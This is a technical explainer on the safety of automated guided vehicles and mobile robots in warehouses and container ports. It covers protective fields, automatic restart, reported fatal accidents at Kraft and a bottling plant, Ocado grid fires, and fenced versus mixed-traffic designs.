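**Wet floors.** If water or dust halves the braking rate to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 1.5 m/s grows from 1.6 to 2.7 m. A truck with a 1.8 m field would then hit a stationary person at nearly 1 m/s, even with the scanner working properly. The site should measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load on the worst floor it expects and size the fields to match, or else limit the truck to about 1.1 m/s whenever that floor may be wet. A loading dock that is open to the rain probably needs a permanent limit, since people are unlikely to remember to change the setting each time.

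**Objects above the scan plane.** A flat scanner beam at shin height can detect the legs of a table but not its top. It also misses the raised forks of a parked truck, a load sticking out from a rack, and someone leaning into the aisle from a platform. The simplest remedy is to keep such things off the route. Where that isn't possible, a second scanner or a 3D sensor can cover the upper part of the autonomous truck's path, and a bumper can stop the truck on contact with anything the sensors miss.

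**People below the scan plane.** A scanner can miss someone lying or crawling below its scan plane. DGUV reports a test in which 43 school students tried to crawl under a protective field. 41 got under it at a height of 300 mm, most at 250 mm, and only one at 200 mm. The 2025 edition of ISO 13855 now sets 200 mm as the maximum height for a field that only has to detect whole bodies, and allows 300 mm only if the risk assessment shows that this is sufficient. The test involved fixed fields and people deliberately trying to get underneath, but it is also a good reason to mount a truck's scanner low.

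A truck's raised forks can come down on someone its scanner can't detect. The scanner sits in the truck's body and monitors the floor ahead. It may not cover the space beneath the forks, because a detection field there would detect every pallet the truck picks up. The usual remedies are to travel with the forks low and to raise them only at the rack. If people have any reason to reach under the forks, the truck also needs a sensor for that space or a device that holds the forks up.

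**Muted fields.** A truck mutes its detection at a rack or conveyor because it would otherwise treat its destination as an obstacle. The standard limits it to 0.3 m/s there, but if the muting doesn't end when it should, the truck can leave the rack and accelerate while unable to detect anybody. The controller can prevent this by allowing muting only at a confirmed position and for a fixed time, and by stopping the truck if it exceeds 0.3 m/s while detection is muted. Detectors can also be installed in the building. Leuze describes a transfer station where fixed scanners monitor the whole area for people. When an AGV drives in, the system recognises its outline and excludes only that outline from the protective fields.

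### A truck that restarted by itself

Most protective stops end with an automatic restart. MiR's robot stays still until its protective field has been clear for at least two seconds, and Dematic cites a delay of about three seconds for its AGVs. Automatic restart works when a pedestrian has crossed the aisle and left, but it is dangerous when the field is clear and the person is still within reach of the machine.

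This seems to have killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the state's investigators of fatal work accidents, describes the accident. The plant used driverless forklifts that stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap, which workers called "stringers", often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. When a strip hung into the detection field, the forklift stopped.

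The investigators believe the coordinator bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the detection field, to pull a strip away. Removing the strip cleared the field, so the truck resumed its task, and the forks came down and crushed him against its wheel cover. A colleague found him slumped over the truck and pressed the emergency stop after it began to move again. Nobody saw the accident, and the report describes its data as preliminary.

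The manufacturer had foreseen the hazard and instructed workers in its manual to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle and to reset the truck by hand afterwards. Signs on the truck also warned people not to stand under the forks. The investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks, but no changes to the truck. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, adds that employers should put the manufacturer's requirements into their own written procedures.

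A site can start training immediately and apply it to trucks it already owns, and the coordinator would probably have survived if he had pressed the button. But colleagues said stringers often set off alarms. If workers removed ten a day and followed the procedure 99% of the time, somebody would still reach under a live truck about 36 times a year. Workers also had to press a button and reset the truck to follow the procedure, when just pulling off the plastic got it moving again.

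Redesign is the better response to this death, and it could start with better plastic wrapping, so that no one has a reason to reach under the forks. Removing that reason is the first step in ISO 12100's order of risk reduction. The truck could also have kept its forks raised until someone reset it, or had a sensor beneath them.

Whether to allow automatic restart in general is a harder question. A manual reset after every stop would have prevented the truck from moving, but it would make a shared floor impractical. In the example with 120 encounters an hour, one-minute resets would take up 120 of the fleet's 480 vehicle-minutes, or 25% instead of 4%.

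One solution is a timer. If the field clears within ten seconds, somebody has probably walked past, and the truck can go on. If it stays blocked for longer, the obstruction is probably an object that a person will have to remove, so the truck should wait for a manual reset. Two such stops an hour would take up two vehicle-minutes, less than half a percent of the fleet's time. The reset button should be where the person pressing it can see under the forks. The timer wouldn't protect somebody who pulled the plastic away in the first ten seconds, so a truck that has stopped with its forks raised should perhaps always wait for a reset.

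The current edition of ISO 3691-4, published in 2023, is newer than this truck. It has a clause headed "Avoidance of automatic restart", which ISO defines as resuming "without outside input" after the cause of the stop has cleared. A buyer should ask the supplier after which stops the truck restarts automatically, and whether these include stops with the load raised.

### The death in Granite City

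The other well-known death is harder to learn from. Early on 7 August 2012, someone at a Kraft warehouse in Granite City, Illinois, found a worker pinned between a laser-guided AGV and a metal rack. His job was to oversee the AGVs. *Death by AGV is a Tragic Surprise*, a column in the trade magazine MH&L, argued within days that following proper procedures should have prevented the accident, and ended with a call to always provide training.

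A second column, MH&L's *Fate's Often our Cruelest Teacher* (2012), acknowledged that nobody had yet determined whether training was the problem. An OSHA spokesman told the magazine that the agency had "not had this type of event before", though he found three earlier citations involving automated vehicles.

FastDOL's *Establishment profile KRAFT FOODS GROUP, INC* shows that OSHA eventually issued one serious citation under the employer's general duty, with an initial penalty of $7,000. An inspector issuing such a citation has to document that the employer knew or should have known of the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it, according to MH&L. OSHA therefore thought Kraft could have reduced the hazard, but the citation data don't show whether that meant training or a change to the equipment.

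The published accounts also don't explain how the man came to be between the AGV and the rack, or why the AGV didn't stop. The AGV may have muted its detection, the man may have been repairing the vehicle, or he may have stepped into its path too late for it to stop. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Training still looks like the weaker answer, because a man who oversaw the AGVs presumably knew more about them than most of his colleagues. Redesign would help more where a truck can pin someone against a rack. With half a metre of clearance, he might have had room to stand. OSHA's record includes the keyword "asphyxiated", which suggests that the AGV may have kept pressing on him after the impact. ISO calls the force that a bumper applies once the truck has stopped "static force". A soft bumper reduces it, and an alarm that sounds when a bumper trips could bring help before someone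 happens to walk past. The 2020 zone table also has a column for a stop control within 600 mm, which trucks with more than 500 mm of clearance all round don't need. In a tighter gap, such a control would at least be within a trapped person's reach.

### 3D sensors, cameras and wearable tags

After the Granite City death, engineers at the US standards institute NIST recommended that AGVs carry 3D sensors in addition to their scanners, because 3D sensors can detect overhanging objects as well as those on the ground. No such sensor was safety-rated at the time, according to MH&L's *Let's Kill Future “Death by AGV” Stories* (2012).

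By 2026 manufacturers could certify 3D laser scanners and stereo cameras against standards. DGUV lists IEC 61496-3, with a new edition from August 2025, for the scanners and a technical specification, IEC/TS 61496-4-3, for the cameras. However, ISO 13855:2025 mentions 3D systems without specifying how to position their detection zones, so DGUV adapted the rules for flat fields. In its example, a fixed sensor above a robot needs a separation of 1.45 m if it can detect objects of 70 mm. If it can detect objects of 55 mm, it needs only 0.97 m, because it detects an upper arm before the person has reached as far in.

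A 3D sensor or stereo camera can be safety-rated, but many aren't. A buyer needs a certificate that covers the particular model, states its performance level (PL) and includes use on a moving vehicle. Under ISO 3691-4, a camera rated PL c can't be a truck's only means of detecting people. It can still supplement a PL d scanner, for instance by stopping the truck before it hits an overhanging load.

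DGUV advises keeping a 3D sensor's detection zone off the floor, because the sensor would otherwise detect the floor as an obstacle. A truck carrying the sensor pitches forward when it brakes, and a tilt of one degree lowers the far end of a 3 m zone by about 5 cm. The designer has to raise the bottom of the zone to allow for this, which makes the sensor more likely to miss a foot. For now, it seems more sensible to combine a low flat scanner for legs with a 3D sensor for everything above.

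Unlike a scanner, an ordinary camera with software that recognises people can tell a person from a pallet or, when mounted on a wall, cover a blind corner, but its reliability is hard to prove. A manufacturer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. A fleet of 100 trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take five years to accumulate those hours, and a software update could mean starting again. Unless such a camera has a safety certificate, a site should use it to slow trucks down early and leave the protective stop to the scanner. If the system keeps learning, the EU's requirement for an independent assessment also applies.

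Wearable radio tags can warn of somebody behind a rack whom no scanner or camera could detect. Schoonover and colleagues mention such warnings, but for operators of remote-controlled demolition robots, and only as something to consider. The main weakness of simple tags is that if a battery dies or a visitor has no tag, the truck receives no signal and drives on as though the aisle were empty. Even if 99% of people wore a working tag, 7,200 of the 720,000 annual encounters would involve someone without one. A door that opens only for a working tag would reduce that number, but such strict access control is already a step towards segregation.

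## Robots and people in warehouses

Amazon fences off its largest robot floors from most staff, and the technicians who go inside wear vests with radio tags that the robots detect. Some other warehouses use closed storage grids, where robots run on top of a dense block of bins and people enter only for repairs. Others use open aisles, where autonomous mobile robots share the floor with pickers and often with forklifts.

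| Layout | Where people and machines still meet | What sets the pace of work | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fenced floor | Stations at the edge; fallen items and repairs inside | Arriving shelves and hourly targets | Strain injuries at the stations |
| Closed grid | Ports where bins come out; stuck robots inside | Arriving bins and targets | One fault stops the whole grid; rarely, a fire |
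| Open aisles | Everywhere, especially rack ends, docks and chargers | Fleet software, walking distance and targets | Blocked aisles and objects that the sensors miss |

The last column is partly a judgement, because operators don't publish failure counts by layout.

### Amazon's fenced floors

Amazon's drive units carry shelving units called pods to the stations. The pods are 77 to 86 inches tall (about 2.0 to 2.2 m), according to a National Safety Council case study. One employee stows stock in a pod, and another picks it out when a customer orders it. A manager in Texas told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night as a picker, but pickers now stand in one spot.

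Amazon explains that a central controller assigns each of these robots a path along lines of stickers on the floor. An AI model called DeepFleet coordinates thousands of drive units and has cut robot travel time by 10%, according to *Amazon Supply Chain and Fulfillment*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

Amazon delivered its millionth robot in 2025 and had robots at more than 300 facilities, according to The Robot Report. That averages about 3,300 per facility. *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) puts the fleet at well over a million, perhaps 1.5 million.

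### Fetching a fallen item

When items fall out of pods, someone has to go onto the floor to fetch them. On a floor with 1,000 drive units, stopping all of them for a five-minute entry would lose 5,000 vehicle-minutes, while stopping only the nearest 20 would lose 100. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to let technicians in while most of the robots keep moving.

An Amazon Robotics vice president said in comments reprinted by Retail Gazette that staff used to mark the grid cells where they would be working so that the traffic planner could route robots around them. This was a software block like the one described earlier, with the robots' own obstacle avoidance as a backup.

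The vest makes the blocked area move with the person. In Amazon's account, a technician activates an "access path" on the vest and walks out to the item. The robots slow down or take another route, and any that still get too close stop. About 25 to 30 people per shift wear the vest at the Californian site Amazon describes. At the Texas warehouse GeekWire visited, a green light on the vest showed that nearby drive units had paused, and the technician could check them on a live diagram.

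A fenced floor that authorised people can enter while machines are moving works like a restricted zone, as ISO 3691-4 uses the term. The fence keeps out anyone without a vest, but people wearing one share the floor with the machines.

The vest may share the weakness of the radio tags described earlier, since Amazon doesn't explain what the robots do if the battery dies or a pod blocks the signal. At sites that copy the idea, robots should stop if they lose the signal from a vest inside the fence. A light that goes out when the link fails would at least warn the wearer. Even with these measures, isolation is still necessary when a technician repairs a drive unit.

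### Who sets the pace at the stations

Pickers and stowers stay outside the fence, so their main danger is the strain described earlier, which depends partly on how fast they have to work.

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, lists three ways Amazon controls the pace of warehouse work. Workers must complete a certain number of tasks per hour, finish each task within a set time, and limit the time they spend between tasks. The report says Amazon falsely denies that workers have quotas.

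The two sides also disagree about an internal study called Project Elderwand. According to the committee's staff, the study identified the maximum number of repetitions pickers could do without risking back injuries and found that pickers regularly exceeded it. Amazon then rejected a proposal to lower the rate. Amazon says Elderwand was a pilot of forced breaks and that the breaks were ineffective. The committee's staff agree that short breaks didn't reduce these injuries, so the remaining dispute is about the limit on repetitions.

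A fenced floor makes such a limit easy to apply, because a picker can't handle an item before its pod arrives. The site could cap the rate in the software that sends the pods. Amazon's software already prompts stowers to put light items on the high shelves and heavy ones around the middle of the body, according to GeekWire. That reduces the strain of each lift but not the number of lifts.

### Proteus outside the fence

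Proteus is Amazon's robot for floors where people walk. In a company video that Fortune (2022) describes, it emits a green beam as it travels, and if somebody steps into the beam, it waits until they have moved. Proteus is only 20 cm tall. It drives under a wheeled cart full of packages, lifts it and carries it through the outbound area. Unlike a drive unit, Proteus is an AMR and has its own map of its surroundings.

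AWS says Proteus needs "no special vests, beacons, or physical barriers". Protection therefore no longer depends on what a person is wearing, which matters at a dock, where a visitor may turn up without a vest or any training. But the robot's sensors now have to work every time it encounters someone. AWS says the robot uses AI models for vision and decision-making and lidar for real-time navigation, but doesn't explain which of these the protective stop depends on.

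A cart can weigh 800 pounds (about 360 kg). At an assumed speed of 1 m/s, the cart alone has 180 J of kinetic energy, about three times that of the 50 kg robot in the earlier energy table. If it pinned someone against a wall, with the same 10 cm of compression, the average force would be 1.8 kN, well above the limits for collaborative arms.

Sharing the floor also creates work for people. Amazon employs "floor monitors" to clear spills and stray objects from the robots' area. Technicians clean the cameras and sensors and run diagnostic tests as part of a 13-week maintenance routine. A dirty sensor is more dangerous on the dock, where it can put pedestrians at risk, than on a fenced floor, where the risk is mostly to pods and other robots.

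Charging adds trips that carry no goods. About every two hours, Proteus backs into a charging dock for 15 minutes. A robot that works two ten-hour shifts makes about nine of these trips a day, so a fleet of 50 makes about 450. Placing the chargers beside the outbound area and away from walkways would prevent many encounters with people. A reversing robot could also crush someone behind it, so that space needs to be checked.

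An early objection to unfenced robots was that they would be slow. An outside adviser told Vision Systems Design that such robots travel more slowly than people for safety and stop when they detect an obstacle. At a busy dock, one stopped robot can delay those behind it while lorries wait. The pace of work there depends mainly on when lorries arrive, since Amazon's warehouse management system sends Proteus robots a signal when a lorry is arriving and needs a cart.

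Proteus has spread slowly. In June 2026, four years after the robot's launch, Amazon reported that Proteus was working at 25 US fulfilment centres, and only in dock areas. *Mobile AI Warehouse Robots Featured in Amazon's $12 Billion Europe Push* (Davey, 2026), a Reuters story, gives the same figures. Even if each centre had 200 Proteus robots, they would make up only half a percent of a million-robot fleet. Some buildings had gained an area that robots and people share, but Proteus had not replaced Amazon's fences.

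Amazon is developing a version that can move goods anywhere in a building and take instructions in ordinary language. An employee describes the job, and the robot works out the priority, route and timing. According to the main text of Amazon's page, the robot is still in laboratory pilots and Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027, although a caption on the same page reads that it "can now operate anywhere".

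Even if this version has a good record at the docks, it may not be safe elsewhere, where there are more rack ends, more kinds of work and possibly more forklifts. A misunderstood instruction could also send it down the wrong aisle, so its protective stop must work wherever it goes.

### Closed storage grids

A closed grid leaves even less room for people. The online grocer Ocado had two in its warehouse in Andover, England, each about 120 m long, 80 m wide and 6 m high. More than 500 robots picked goods from above. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes the grids as "not designed for human access".

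AutoStore sells a similar system, in which robots bring bins to workers at openings called ports. Workers' hands come close to moving machinery there, so the ports have emergency stops, guards and hatches to prevent crushing injuries, according to AutoStore's *Product Safety*. Workers handle one bin after another, much as they do at an Amazon station, so a warehouse using the system has the same problem with pace and can use the same remedy, a cap on how fast the bins arrive.

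Pio, which supplies a system based on AutoStore's technology, tells customers to enter the grid only in emergencies, such as when somebody has to move a robot by hand. Pio's *How to enter and exit the grid* limits entry to certified users. The user stops the system from a console, waits for a steady yellow light and requests that the door unlock. They then take a key from a lock beside the console, and the door opens about ten seconds later. Nobody can get in without removing the key, and the system can't start until somebody has returned the key and locked the door.

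Möller's *Preventive Maintenance Procedures for AutoStore R5 Robots* describes an emergency-stop test in which all movement must end within 20 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s could cover 32 m in that time, so waiting for the light is essential.

A single key protects only the person who carries it, so a site that ever sends in two people also needs the personal locks described earlier. Pio's exit steps include a check that robots and bins are in place, but no check that everybody is out.

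Movement inside is also restricted. Pio's *Inside the grid* requires a service vehicle at all times and forbids moving bins by hand. If a bin is hard to reach, the user moves robots to clear the way.

The main everyday failure is a stuck robot, because all the others must stop when a person enters the grid to free it. As on a large fenced floor, the losses grow faster than the number of robots. The patent *Robotic service device and handling method* proposes a service device that runs on the grid. If the device can rescue a stuck robot or clean the rails, people don't have to enter the grid to do so.

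### Fires that people could not reach

Ocado's worst failures were fires. At its Andover warehouse in February 2019, an electrical arc started a fire at 01:41 while a robot was charging. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that a plastic lid on a robot caught fire. The smoke detection system failed, and an engineer noticed the fire only at 02:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves and switched off the sprinklers for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. They called the fire service about an hour after the fire started.

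The fire lasted four days and destroyed the building, at a cost Ocado put at £100 million. Crews from seven fire services could not reach the centre of the fire. Another fire started in July 2021, at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, after three robots collided (Bateman, 2021, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). About 800 staff got out and nobody reported an injury (London Fire Brigade, 2021, *Fire at commercial property*), but firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control.

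Both fires show a drawback of removing people from a storage area. Hampshire's report contrasts the grid with a traditional warehouse, where forklift aisles separate the racks. Taking out the aisles saves space but also removes the gaps that slow a fire and the routes firefighters use. A grid with nobody inside depends on automatic detection, especially around the chargers. Staff should call the fire service at the first sign of smoke, and only the fire service should be able to order the sprinklers off.

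AutoStore says it has run more than 100 fire tests since 2009. It also worked with the testing company UL to develop a way for firefighters to take a grid apart using standard fire-engine equipment and a special tool for removing bins. A buyer should arrange for the local fire service to practise this before the grid opens.

### Shared aisles at DHL

The logistics company DHL uses autonomous mobile robots made by Locus Robotics in ordinary warehouse aisles. People take items from the shelves and load them onto the robots, which carry them. DHL says the robots navigate without markers and avoid obstacles. Because the aisles need no fence or floor grid, DHL can add robots for a busy season and move them elsewhere afterwards.

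DHL's *How robotic picking is revolutionizing warehouse productivity* reported in June 2023 that 3,000 of these robots had helped pick more than 250 million items. The total has since passed one billion, according to Automated Warehouse's *DHL Supply Chain completes 1B picks with Locus Robotics*. DHL (2026) counted more than 8,000 collaborative robots across its operations in March 2026, though that figure may include other kinds of robot.

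DHL claims that the robots raise the number of items picked per hour by 30 to 180%, but the figures come from DHL and Locus, which both benefit from high ones. A 180% increase would take a picker from 100 items an hour to 280, so a fleet manager should track strain injuries here too.

People meet the robots at every shelf, and the ends of the racks deserve particular attention. In *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (2026), Haney, Ammons and Choi had 56 people load boxes onto a virtual robot that travelled either straight down an aisle or around the end of a shelf, at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, average surprise on a scale from 1 to 6 was 1.28 on the straight path and 1.72 on the curved one. The path made no significant difference at the lower speeds.

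These ratings are all low, and a virtual robot can't hurt anyone. Even so, they are another reason to slow robots to about 1 m/s at rack ends. Slowing them further may not make people feel safer. On the curved path, participants trusted the robot more at 1.0 m/s than at 0.5 m/s.

### Why manual forklifts complicate a shared floor

An AMR that stops for an approaching forklift can still be hit. A forklift travelling at 3 m/s needs about 5.3 m to stop if the driver takes a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s². If a low robot comes out from behind a rack 4 m ahead, the forklift will hit it even if the robot stops at once. The driver may not notice the robot at all if a pallet on the forks blocks the view.

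An AMR can also miss forks above or below its scan plane. MiR's *General safety precautions* warns that the company's robot can't reliably detect such forks or empty pallets. Suppose the truck from the stopping-distance example, with its 1.8 m protective field, drives towards a parked forklift whose forks extend 1.2 m from its body, above or below the scan plane. When the scanner detects the forklift's body, the tips of the forks are only 0.6 m away. The truck hits them at about 1.4 m/s, only slightly below its full speed.

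Order pickers, forklifts that lift the driver up to the shelves, add a hazard for the person on board. In *Robots, Forklifts, and AI for Safer, Smarter Warehouses*, written for Locus, Moyer (2025) explains that a robot may fail to detect a raised platform and drive underneath it. If there is no camera below the platform, the driver may then lower it onto the robot. Moyer proposes using machine learning to recognise forklifts and linking forklift tracking to the robots' fleet software. Moyer writes that Locus robots "will be able to" recognise forklifts this way, so buyers have reason to ask for a demonstration with raised forks and platforms.

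The Senate committee's staff found that Amazon rushed workers through safety training for forklifts and similar trucks, and that some felt unqualified to drive them. Where forklifts and robots share a floor, a new driver also has to learn where the robots come from, when they stop, and that they may not detect a forklift's forks.

The most dependable solution is to keep forklifts and AMRs from using the same aisle at the same time. Forklifts can restock at night, or the fleet software can close an aisle to robots while an order picker works there. A software block isn't enough to protect someone on a raised platform, though. MiR warns that its "forbidden zones" aren't safety-rated and recommends physical barriers or obstacles that the safety scanners can detect. Portable barriers across both ends of the aisle, each with a panel at scanner height, would stop the robots even if the map were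 wrong.

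## Automated vehicles in container ports

A portable barrier that can keep a small robot out of a warehouse aisle wouldn't stop the vehicles in a container port. Konecranes' *Automated Guided Vehicles* lists its Lift AGV at 31 or 39 tonnes unladen, depending on battery type, and Konecranes gives the payload of its port AGVs as 70 tonnes. At an assumed 20 km/h, a fully loaded 39-tonne vehicle has about 1,000 times the kinetic energy of the warehouse truck in the earlier examples. According to Kalmar's *Safety first in mixed-traffic operations* (2019), automated port equipment usually runs in a closed area behind barriers and gates with access control.

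### Why terminals chose fences

Weight is only one reason ports fence off automated vehicles. A standard container is about 2.6 m high, so a stack of four is taller than 10 m, and neither a driver nor a sensor can detect a person about to step out from behind it. The vehicles also repeat the same trips between the quay and the storage yard, and few of those trips need a person on the ground. A fence therefore interrupts much less work than it would in a warehouse aisle full of pickers.

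APM Terminals began designing its Maasvlakte II terminal in Rotterdam in 2008. The project manager wanted a site where nobody came near the large machines, according to Maritimedanmark.dk's *Robotter tager det farlige arbejde*. The same article reports eight fatal accidents at the company's terminals in the first seven months of 2014, mainly in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. They typically involved lorries driving inside the port, where a driver might leave the cab and walk off alone. The Maasvlakte II design, begun six years earlier, was meant to prevent accidents of this kind.

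Full segregation is expensive and easiest to build into a new terminal. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, quotes one estimate that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU before automation pays off. (A TEU is the volume of one 20-foot container.) A few US ports and operators thought recovering the cost of automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more. Driverless trucks that can use the existing roads are therefore attractive to an older port.

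### From the quay crane to the lorry

APM Terminals' *Automation and Safety Performance* describes how an import container crosses Maasvlakte II:

1. A remote-controlled quay crane lifts it off the ship and places it on a Lift AGV, which can carry two containers.
2. The AGV follows a grid of transponders to the yard and sets the container down on a rack.
3. An automated stacking crane, which runs on rails above the stacks, takes the container from the rack into storage.
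4. A stacking crane later moves it to the rail terminal or onto a lorry.

The racks let a Lift AGV set down its containers and leave, whereas an ordinary port AGV has to wait at the yard until a crane unloads it. Robots also change the AGVs' batteries, which removes one routine reason for people to enter the area.

Automating the vehicles in a container port does little to protect workers whose own jobs are still manual. Dockworkers called lashers secure the containers on the ship, and somebody on the quay has to fit or remove twistlocks, the devices that lock containers together at the corners. In September 2019 a lashing company reported an accident at Rotterdam World Gateway, another automated terminal on the Maasvlakte. Its worker had wanted to move some stacker bins, according to the notification on the Dutch government's website (Rijksoverheid, 2020).

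Refrigerated containers need power connections and checks. ICT Group's *Port Logistics Process Control System for Automated Container Terminals*, a supplier's brochure, describes a system that directs AGVs and stacking cranes and also sends work orders to manned straddle carriers and "reefer cars". When one system directs both manned and driverless machines, a wrong entry about where people are working can affect all of them.

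At the lorry exchange, people and automated cranes are a few metres apart. Drivers at Maasvlakte II park in a marked place, get out and wait in a secure area while the crane loads the lorry. Getting out protects them from a container coming down on the cab but puts them on foot near other lorries. In 2024 the terminal re-marked a path through the middle of its truck parking lot because pedestrians couldn't see it well enough, according to APM Terminals' *Improved pedestrian safety in truck parking lot* (2024). That risk is outside the fence, so an audit of the automated area alone would not cover it.

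### Entering the fenced area at Maasvlakte II

Employees and contractors regularly enter the automated area, for instance to do maintenance. According to APM Terminals' *Safe operation*, they follow a strict procedure, and the system then virtually blocks part of the area and signals vehicles not to drive there. Vehicles elsewhere keep working.

The operator later improved the system so that it can close a smaller part of the site. APM Terminals now has 73 Lift AGVs there, so keeping each closed area small saves a lot of working time, as it does on Amazon's fenced floors.

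However, a smaller block leaves less distance between the technician and the nearest moving vehicle. Suppose an AGV crosses the edge of the block by mistake at 20 km/h, and the system immediately orders it to stop. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 1 m/s², the AGV needs 18 m to stop. It would still be moving at about 15 km/h when it hit a technician working 10 m inside the edge. The block therefore has to include a buffer as long as the stopping distance, however small the job is.

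### If the block is wrong

A buffer around a closed area does not protect workers if the wrong area has been closed. This is a long-standing problem on railways. On 14 March 2024, a train travelling at about 110 mph nearly hit a track worker in Lancashire. RAIB's *Near miss at Euxton Junction* (2024) reports that the worker believed the line was closed, but the closure agreed with the signaller applied to the adjacent line. In a port, a technician and a control room operator could make the same mistake with two parallel AGV lanes.

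If technicians enter a terminal's automated area ten times a day and the terminal blocks the wrong lane once in 10,000 entries, a technician will end up working in an unblocked lane about once every three years. On a busy route, an automated guided vehicle (AGV) would probably drive down that lane before the technician had finished.

Central control makes the error worse because every vehicle follows the same wrong block. AGV systems have so far mainly used central routing and driving methods, according to *Autonomous Driving on Container Terminals* (van Leeuwen, 2019). As with software blocks in a warehouse, a technician relying on a wrong block needs protection that doesn't depend on the map, such as personnel detection on the AGVs. APM Terminals' short public description mentions no such protection for the blocked area, so a terminal copying the method should ask what protection is in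 place.

The block can also be right at first and fail later:

- **A vehicle doesn't receive the message.** Losing the radio link should stop it, but it must also stay stopped until everyone is clear. In Western Australia, two driverless mine trucks that had stopped after a communications failure drove forward as operators tried to board them (WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*).
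- **Somebody releases the block too early.** Personal keys like those described earlier could hold a virtual block in place until everyone is out. Fortress Safety's *Automated Rubber Tyred Gantry*, a page from a maker of interlocks, describes one for automated yard cranes.
- **A crane reaches in.** A block that applies only to vehicles leaves a technician near the racks exposed to the stacking crane.

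A key wouldn't correct a block placed on the wrong lane. To catch that error, the technician could carry a locator, and the gate could stay locked until the system had compared the planned work position with the blocked lane. Large lane numbers on the ground are cheaper, and the technician can read them back to the control room on arrival, but by then the technician is already in the lane.

### Terminals with mixed traffic

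At the Port of Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, driverless trucks share roads with conventional vehicles rather than running in a fully separated zone, according to Trans.info's *Felixstowe to expand autonomous truck fleet to 100 units*. The trucks, built by the Chinese company Westwell, started work on the quayside on 22 April 2024, in the first of four phases, and followed predesignated routes (WorldCargo News, 2024). The port had 34 of them in September 2025, when it ordered another 34. A third order will bring the fleet to 100.

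The port's owner, Hutchison Ports, first tried the trucks at Terminal D in Laem Chabang, Thailand, in 2020. Terminal D was still using autonomous equipment after an expansion in December 2025 (Container News' *HPT adds three remote-control quay cranes at Terminal D*). Hutchison has also taken the design to Hong Kong, where six trucks without cabs were working alongside conventional vehicles at Terminal 4 in April 2026 (Maritime Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong’s First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026)).

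The main rules at the two older sites come from the Port of Felixstowe's *Haulier Information* and from Hutchison Ports:

| | Felixstowe | Laem Chabang, Terminal D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top speed | 20 mph (32 km/h), the limit for the whole port | 30 km/h, the limit for all trucks |
| Safety driver on board | Impossible in the second batch, which has no cabs | Impossible, as the trucks have no cabs |
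| Junctions | All other traffic gives way, also at the ends of container rows | Signs and landmarks, with special traffic rules |
| Overtaking a driverless truck | Forbidden | Not specified |
| Manned trucks' drivers | Stay in the cab after an incident unless that is unsafe | Stay in the cab except in an emergency |

The details about cabs come from Telematics Wire's *Autonomous truck fleet expands at UK’s port of Felixstowe* (2025) and from Hutchison Ports. A truck without a cab has nobody on board to take over if the sensors miss something, so its own emergency stop has to work. According to Felixstowe's guidance, this function deals with unexpected obstacles, people and vehicles. The guidance gives no performance level, which is the first thing a buyer should ask for.

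Terminals with mixed traffic still separate some people from the automated vehicles. At Laem Chabang, driverless trucks share the road with people in cabs, but the terminal keeps people on foot away from the trucks as far as it can. It moved its twistlock workers from beneath the quay cranes to a protected station further back, and it put the staff who check containers into a cabin with cameras. Software linked to the CCTV system detects people in restricted areas and alerts a safety team. Lorry drivers are right to get out of their cabs at Maasvlakte II, but doing so at Laem Chabang is dangerous.

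Felixstowe's rule requires human drivers to give way to driverless trucks, so the trucks don't have to predict whether a driver will let them through. But this relies on every visiting haulier knowing the rule, and a port may have many drivers to train. Laem Chabang aimed its training at more than 30,000. If 100 driverless trucks each meet 50 manned vehicles a day at junctions, and drivers give way correctly 99.9% of the time, the trucks will still have to handle an average of five failures a day.

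A truck travelling at 20 mph needs about 24 m to stop, assuming a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 2 m/s². If a lorry comes out from behind a stack 10 m ahead, an emergency stop can't prevent a collision. The truck has to approach such corners more slowly, even when it has right of way.

Another Felixstowe rule lets a lorry pull into a container row ahead of a driverless truck if it keeps 8 m away. On the same assumptions, the driverless truck can stop within 8 m only at speeds up to about 17 km/h. The guidance also describes 8 m as "one truck and trailer length", although a 40-foot container alone is more than 12 m long. A haulier who judges the gap by truck length will therefore leave much more room, and be safer, than one who goes by the 8 m figure.

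As the driverless fleet grows, the risk will rise and fall with the share of encounters that are between a driverless and a manned vehicle. If vehicles meet at random, that share is 32% when a fifth of them are driverless, 50% when half are, and 32% again when four fifths are. It will never reach zero at a port like Felixstowe, because visiting lorries will still have drivers.

Neither segregation nor shared space has become the standard design for container ports. Maasvlakte II has ordered 30 automated terminal trucks that can work in mixed traffic and expects them in service in the first quarter of 2027, according to APM Terminals' *Three-party agreement fast-tracks innovation*. The terminal is also still adding AGVs to its automated system, and in September 2026 it received the 1,000th AGV built by Konecranes (APM Terminals).

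### How little the injury figures prove

No public record compares injuries at fenced and mixed-traffic terminals. *Port of Felixstowe expands automation but silent on jobs* reports that the port declined to tell a local news site whether its first 34 trucks had been in any safety incidents, so the absence of published accidents there is weak evidence of safety.

Laem Chabang's 15 trucks had moved more than 334,000 TEU by the time Felixstowe was preparing for its own fleet, according to Splash247's *Felixstowe readies for autonomous trucks*. Even if that work had caused no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about nine per million TEU, at 95% confidence.

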